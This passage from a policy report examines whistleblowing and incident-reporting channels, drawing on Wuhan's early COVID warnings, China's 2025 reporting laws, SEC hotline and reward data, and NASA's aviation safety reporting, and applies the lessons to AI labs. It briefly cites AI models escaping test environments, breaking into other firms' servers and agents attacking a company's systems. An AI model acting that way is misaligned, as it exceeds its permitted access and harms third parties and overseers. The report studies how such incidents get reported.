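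These accounts agree that Beijing knew by 31 December but differ over how it found out. Yang cites two separate sources for Gao's discovery, and the deputy's remark supports his account. The Oxford chronology is adapted from Yang's book, so it is not independent confirmation. The Congressional Research Service records that the city commission alerted Beijing on 31 December. If the commission would have done so anyway, the leaks gave the national authorities less than a day's extra warning.

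The leaks may have mattered more abroad. Yicai confirmed the leaked notices by calling the commission's public hotline, ProMED carried a translation, and WHO's headquarters in Geneva saw it and asked its China office to follow up. Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021) adds that the China office also found the commission's statement on 31 December. WHO might therefore have heard that day without the leaks, but only if the commission would have published its statement anyway. The commission published about 22 hours after the first leak and a little over three hours after Yicai's report. This sequence suggests that pressure from the press prompted the statement, but doesn't prove it.

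On 1 January, WHO formally asked China to verify the outbreak. International rules give a government 24 hours to answer. According to its official timeline, China began regularly informing WHO on 3 January.

Neither route quickly established the most important fact, that people were infecting each other. Zhang suspected it on 27 December, but China didn't confirm it publicly until 20 January, 24 days later. Part of the delay came from how officials defined a case. The joint investigation team's definition of 30 December covered only people exposed to the seafood market and their relatives. On 3 January doctors at Zhongnan Hospital identified an infected family of three who had never been to the market, but officials excluded such patients from transfers to the designated hospital. Such a definition tends to confirm the theory behind it, because cases that would contradict the theory aren't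 counted.

On 9 January the same hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system. The system showed that the submission had succeeded, but the cases then disappeared. Between 11 and 16 January the city's official total stayed at 41. A later China CDC study found that there had already been 104 cases in December, 15 of them fatal.

### The reprimand and the inquiry

Officials moved faster against the people who had shared the news. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors", and national television repeated the warning the next day. On 2 January a hospital official rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the pneumonia even with her husband. She obeyed, and later regretted that she had not kept "screaming". On 3 January Li signed a police letter stating that he had made a false statement and severely disturbed social order.

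Human Rights in China dates the police announcement to 3 January and Li's reprimand to 5 January. The earlier dates are more likely, because the Congressional Research Service gives the announcement's exact time and the Oxford chronology gives the same day. It is unclear whether Li was one of the eight.

Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. After public outrage, the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, sent investigators to Wuhan. In their report of 19 March, they called the reprimand inappropriate and recommended that the police revoke it, according to Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020). The police did so that night and apologised to Li's family. China Daily reports that the police station's deputy head received an administrative punishment and the officer who issued the reprimand received a warning.

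The investigators treated the reprimand as a fault in police procedure. The China Media Project (2020) notes that they avoided looking further into why the police had acted at all. They also rejected the "anti-establishment" labels that admirers had given Li, and Global News reports that people online quickly criticised how little they recommended. The investigators did establish how fast the two notices had leaked.

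### The reporting laws of 2025

By October 2020 health officials had drafted a law that would protect people who lawfully reported outbreaks and ban interference with their reports. The law did not pass until April 2025. Yang attributes much of the delay to the government's "zero-Covid" policy of suppressing every outbreak, whose legitimacy depended on emphasizing success rather than the early mistakes.

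Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) reports that the revised law will reward people who promptly detect and report new diseases or unexplained outbreaks, and exempt them from liability. A second law followed in September 2025. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) explains that it requires hospitals and their on-duty staff to report an actual or potential emergency online within two hours. Individuals should report to local authorities or disease control agencies, and they face no liability if the alarm proves unfounded.

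The second law addresses the charge against Li that his information was false. But as Xinhua describes it, the law protects reports to officials, and Li wrote to his classmates. Ai's calls to her hospital's departments might not qualify either. A doctor who did what either of them did could still get into trouble, though a doctor who used a hotline would be much safer than in 2019.

Other changes make reporting less dependent on any single superior. Authorities can now apply the strictest controls before anyone has identified a disease. Rules issued in December 2025 add fever clinic visits, online medicine sales, public discussion and other signals to disease monitoring, so an outbreak may show up in the data even if a hospital doesn't report it. Since February 2026, the first people to report a major outbreak have been eligible for a reward.

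Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but doubts that legal bans on concealment can remove officials' career reasons for keeping bad news local. The reforms strengthened the national disease control administration but left it under Party leadership, and local governments kept their authority. NPC Observer's *April 2025* (2025), a newsletter on China's legislature, notes that the revised law expands that authority. Wuhan's mayor had complained that the old law stopped him from disclosing the outbreak without permission, so the change may help, but only when a local government wants to disclose an outbreak.

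### What an AI employee in China could do

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou finds that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment and entered another firm's server. The new health laws would hardly apply. The Public Health Emergency Response Law covers epidemics, unexplained group illness, mass poisoning and other events that seriously affect people's lives and health. A computer break-in would not fit that definition, though a case in which a model helped someone spread a pathogen might.

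The engineer could tell the company first, though neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published a full reporting policy. The main official route for such an event relies on companies to report it. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required network operators to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents to its provincial office within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. But the engineer's managers would decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report and what to write, much as Wuhan's officials decided which patients counted.

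China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let users complain to regulators about a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they leave the same gap for internal models as the European Union's AI Act. Since 2021, market regulators have also offered rewards of up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations. That scheme mainly covers areas such as food, medicines and product safety, and it is unclear whether a report about an AI model would qualify for a reward.

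Publishing the discovery would be riskier. Rules from 2021 generally forbid people to publish a software flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, or to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the maker. If the model got in through such a flaw, sending the log to a foreign evaluator like METR could break these rules. An official who leaked a regulator's internal notice could violate the state secrets law, which since 2024 has also required agencies to protect "work secrets", sensitive information below the level of a state secret.

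Chinese criminal law also provides up to three years in prison, or seven in serious cases, for knowingly spreading false reports of dangers, epidemics or disasters. An honest engineer should therefore be safe from that charge, but Li was also honest, and the police used a lesser public-order law that let them act without a court.

Outsiders can learn very little about whether anyone has used these routes to report a dangerous model. Incident reports go to a government office, and outsiders can't tell whether a manager buried a complaint or nobody made one. Wuhan was an exception because the disease itself produced evidence. Patients turned up at several hospitals, private laboratories in other cities tested their samples, and Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January. A model that misbehaves inside one company may leave evidence only in that company's logs, so concealment could last much longer.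 However, engineers can stop a test run, an option Wuhan's doctors did not have with the virus.

Wuhan is also a case people study because reporting failed there. The same surveillance system had earlier helped to detect several kinds of bird flu in humans, so this one failure is weak evidence of how often Chinese officials suppress warnings. Outside one-party states, warnings can also fail to reach leaders. When OpenAI's responders took the agents' message board offline in July 2026, their leaders did not know what a team in the same company had seen in May.

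## What studies of finance and aviation measured about reporting channels

Measuring how often reporting channels work takes similar records from many organisations over many years, which single cases such as Wuhan can't provide. AI laboratories have published almost no such records, but finance and aviation have plenty. Listed American companies have had to run internal reporting systems since 2002, and NASA has collected safety reports from pilots since 1976.

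### Two million hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, they found that those with more reports went on to have fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and that the amounts were smaller.

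In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two professors gave effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a large but not unusual difference. The companies that used it more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

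The number of reports a company receives depends both on how many problems it has and on how many of them staff report, so a company with more reports may have fewer problems. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 20% of them, while another has 80 and staff report half. The first receives 20 reports and has 80 problems that managers haven't heard about, while the second receives 40 reports and has 40 such problems. Other results in the 2018 version fit this explanation. Companies with weaker corporate governance, and those whose accounts showed more signs of managed earnings, used their reporting systems less.

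The main weakness is that nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random. A well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences researchers have measured. Companies with more reports were also older and more profitable. All the companies were customers of one provider, and the researchers could not read what people had written. NAVEX itself cautions in its *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) that there are no "right" outcomes in such data, because organisations differ in culture and circumstances.

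Most reports did not concern accounting fraud, the problem that had led Congress to require the hotlines. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting 0.7%, or roughly 14,000 of the two million.

### Who exposed large frauds

Hotline records cannot show which problems eventually came to light, or who exposed them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2007 working paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, identified who exposed each of the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 6%, and others the remaining 31%.

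People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the 2002 law that introduced the hotlines, and slightly more than half afterwards.

The researchers also examined frauds against the government, for which an insider can receive a share of the money recovered. They found that these rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and they saw a case for extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. The version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), adds that the prospect of a better reputation is generally a weak incentive to expose fraud.

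The study's main weakness is that it could include only frauds that somebody exposed. The 19% is the employees' share of those cases, not the chance that an employee who sees a fraud will report it. If ten employees knew about each fraud and nine of them always kept quiet, the figure could still be 19%. The shares also depend on how the researchers assigned credit, since a newspaper story may begin with a call from an employee.

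### The people the SEC rewards

In 2010 Congress gave the SEC its own reward programme. People whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. The commission used to publish how many recipients had first reported the problem to their employer.

| Financial year | Recipients | Insiders among them | Who had reported internally |
|---|---|---|---|
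| 2019 | 8 | Not broken down here | 7 of the 8 |
| 2021 | 108 | About 60% | More than 75% of the insiders |
| 2022 | 103 awards | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | 47 | About 62% | None found |
| 2025 | 48 | Not published | Not published |

The first row comes from the SEC (2019) and the second mainly from the SEC (2021). The number of recipients in 2021 is the difference between two cumulative totals. The figure of three quarters, which campaigners for AI whistleblowers also quote, includes insiders who told nobody at the company because they understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew. It leaves out the 40% of recipients who were outsiders, such as defrauded investors, so it represents only about 45% of all recipients.

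The commission then stopped publishing it. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that the report for 2022 omitted this share and five other kinds of information that earlier reports had routinely included. The commission said it publishes the statistics it considers most useful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) brought back the proportion of insiders, but its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) dropped it again. The last published figure on internal reporting is therefore five years old.

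Even a current figure would not be representative of whistleblowers in general, because so few of them receive an award. In 2025 the commission received about 27,000 tips, some 12,000 of them from two people, and rewarded 48 individuals, mostly for information they had sent in earlier years. A recipient must have contributed to a successful case with a large penalty and applied for the money on time. The rules also favour people who went to their employer first, since the commission may raise their award for it. The figures leave out employees who gave up or whose company fixed the problem.

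Two invented examples show how much this matters. In the first, 300 employees report fraud internally, their companies ignore all of them, and all 300 go to the SEC. In the second, 3,000 employees report fraud internally, their companies deal with 2,700 of the reports, and the remaining 300 employees go to the SEC. In both examples, another 100 employees go straight to the SEC, and everyone who reaches it is equally likely to receive an award. The SEC would find in both cases that 75% of recipients had first reported internally, although internal reporting failed completely in the first example and dealt with 90% of reports in the second.

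The two routes can also work together. In 2024 the commission awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal reports had led their employer to investigate and then report itself to the regulator.

### Do outside routes weaken internal reporting?

When the reward programme began, critics widely feared that employees would bypass their companies' own channels. Stubben and Welch found one sign of this, a fall in the share of hotline reports that concerned accounting after Congress created the rewards. Some employees may have taken such information to the SEC instead. But the share would also fall if the number of accounting reports stayed the same while other reports increased. If a company receives 10 accounting reports a year and its other reports rise from 990 to 1,490, the accounting share falls from 1% to about 0.7%. There may also have been less fraud to report, since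 Platt cites research suggesting that the programme deterred some kinds.

Figures for award recipients also suggest this. Over 80% of the insiders who received awards in earlier years had gone to their company first, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, compared with about 75% in 2021. The fall is small, the group is unrepresentative, and one year's awards reflect decisions people made over several earlier years.

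The Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling of February 2018, which denied the main federal protection to people who report only internally, may have had a clearer effect. The SEC thought the ruling might partly explain an increase in tips that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. The law firm Holland & Knight expected the SEC's rule changes of December 2020, which followed the ruling, to encourage more people to report to the SEC first (*Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program*, 2022).

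If the ruling did lead people to report to the SEC, it did so by making internal reporting less safe. This supports protecting both internal reports and reports to an authority, as California's SB 53 and the federal AI bill do.

Some evidence also suggests that the two routes don't compete. The 2018 version of the hotline study found no sign that companies with busier hotlines had more reports to regulators. If employees chose one route or the other, companies with busier hotlines should have had fewer outside reports, though an opposite effect could have offset this. A research review by IZA World of Labor concludes that encouraging internal reports does reduce external ones, partly because companies end up with less fraud. Both findings concern how internal reporting affects external reporting, whereas the critics feared the effect of external reporting on internal reporting.

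On this evidence, the rewards probably drew some financial reports away from company hotlines, but not many. None of these figures measures whether managers take internal reports more seriously when they know staff can go to a regulator.

### Does legal protection reduce retaliation?

There is less evidence on this second claim. The SEC had brought four cases against employers for retaliation by the autumn of 2021, and five by the autumn of 2024. Over the same period, its cases against companies for obstructing reports, often through restrictive contracts, rose from 14 to 32. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in one of these cases. The SEC evidently finds it easier to act against a contract than against a dismissal, probably because the wording of a contract is proof in itself, while an employer can give other reasons for dismissing someone.

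These figures measure enforcement, not how often retaliation occurs. Employees can also sue, and many who suffer retaliation neither sue nor seek enforcement. Beri and Baker's figures on retaliation also can't show whether legal protection reduces it, because their study had no comparison group without that protection.

Counting retaliation cases before and after a new law could mislead. Suppose 100 employees report a danger in the year before the law, and 30 of them suffer retaliation. The law then encourages 200 to report, and 40 suffer retaliation. The number of victims has risen by a third, although the risk to each person who reports has fallen from 30% to 20%. Researchers would have to know how many people reported in each period, and confidential reports are hard to count. Legal protection gives some employees a remedy after retaliation, but whether it makes employers retaliate less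 is an open question.

### How NASA turns reports into warnings

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots.

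The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*), so it soon asked NASA, which cannot fine pilots or ground aircraft, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

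According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning without names to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. They may call the person who wrote the report to clarify a detail. They then return the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof of the report, remove all identifying data and destroy the original. Many of the records go into a public database.

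This differs from an anonymous hotline because NASA knows at first who is reporting and can ask them questions. It then destroys the information that could identify them.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence for it if they meet these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified
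- the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The number of reports depends heavily on how much people fly, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become safer. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

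NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself, but it can sometimes trace a correction to an alert. In 2023 it passed on a concern that pilots at Los Angeles airport could mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use. The airport replied that the area met standards but said it would enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway. NASA also says that reports contributed considerably to the national "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

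It is much harder to show how many accidents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. Flying has changed in many other ways since 1976, and no comparable country was left without such a system at random, which would have allowed a fair comparison. The reports are also voluntary, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. In February 2026 pilots sent in 69% of the reports and mechanics only 3%, which may reflect who knows the system and benefits from the immunity more than where the hazards are.

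### What carries over to AI

The case of the two airliners closely resembles what happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. If a neutral body had received a report in May about what OpenAI's agents were doing, it could have warned every laboratory without naming OpenAI. It would not have needed the power to stop a test, but someone at OpenAI would have had to send the report.

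Removing names protects pilots because thousands of them fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a handful of frontier laboratories exist, so a description of an unreleased model may reveal the company as well as the testers. The neutral body could publish only the general type of failure, which would make the warning less useful, or wait until a second laboratory reported something similar, which would delay it.

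Timing is a problem even without such a wait. Analysts who read reports within five working days would have seen one about OpenAI's alarm of 27 June in time, but they could easily have missed an attack that lasted three days. The SEC route is far slower. In 2021 the SEC found that whistleblowers in seven cases had waited between about two and more than five years before reporting, and the investigations took further time. An employee who sees a model attacking another company's computers first needs someone who can switch the model off.

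Aviation's immunity protects pilots from punishment by the regulator, whereas an AI employee mainly fears punishment by the employer. If no rule forbids what a model did, the regulator also has no penalty to waive. A similar system for AI would therefore have to forbid laboratories from punishing people who use it, and would probably need to protect reports about dangers that break no law.

The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so under the same formula a person who reported a dangerous but lawful release would earn nothing. If a law had been broken, the reward would depend on the size of the fine. At 10 to 30% of the fine, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would yield $100,000 to $300,000, well below the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose when he left OpenAI. A €300 million fine under the European Union's AI Act would yield €30 million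 to €90 million. Rewards that large could persuade employees to give up their shares, but they might also attract more weak tips than a small office could read.

There are too few laboratories to repeat the hotline study, because a 3.9% difference in lawsuits that is detectable among 900 companies would not be detectable among nine. Each laboratory could still keep the kinds of records that Stubben and Welch used, such as how many reports it received, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If it received 50 reports about dangerous model behaviour in a year and 10 of them reached its board or a regulator, it would know the share of reports that is forwarded, which outsiders can so far only guess.
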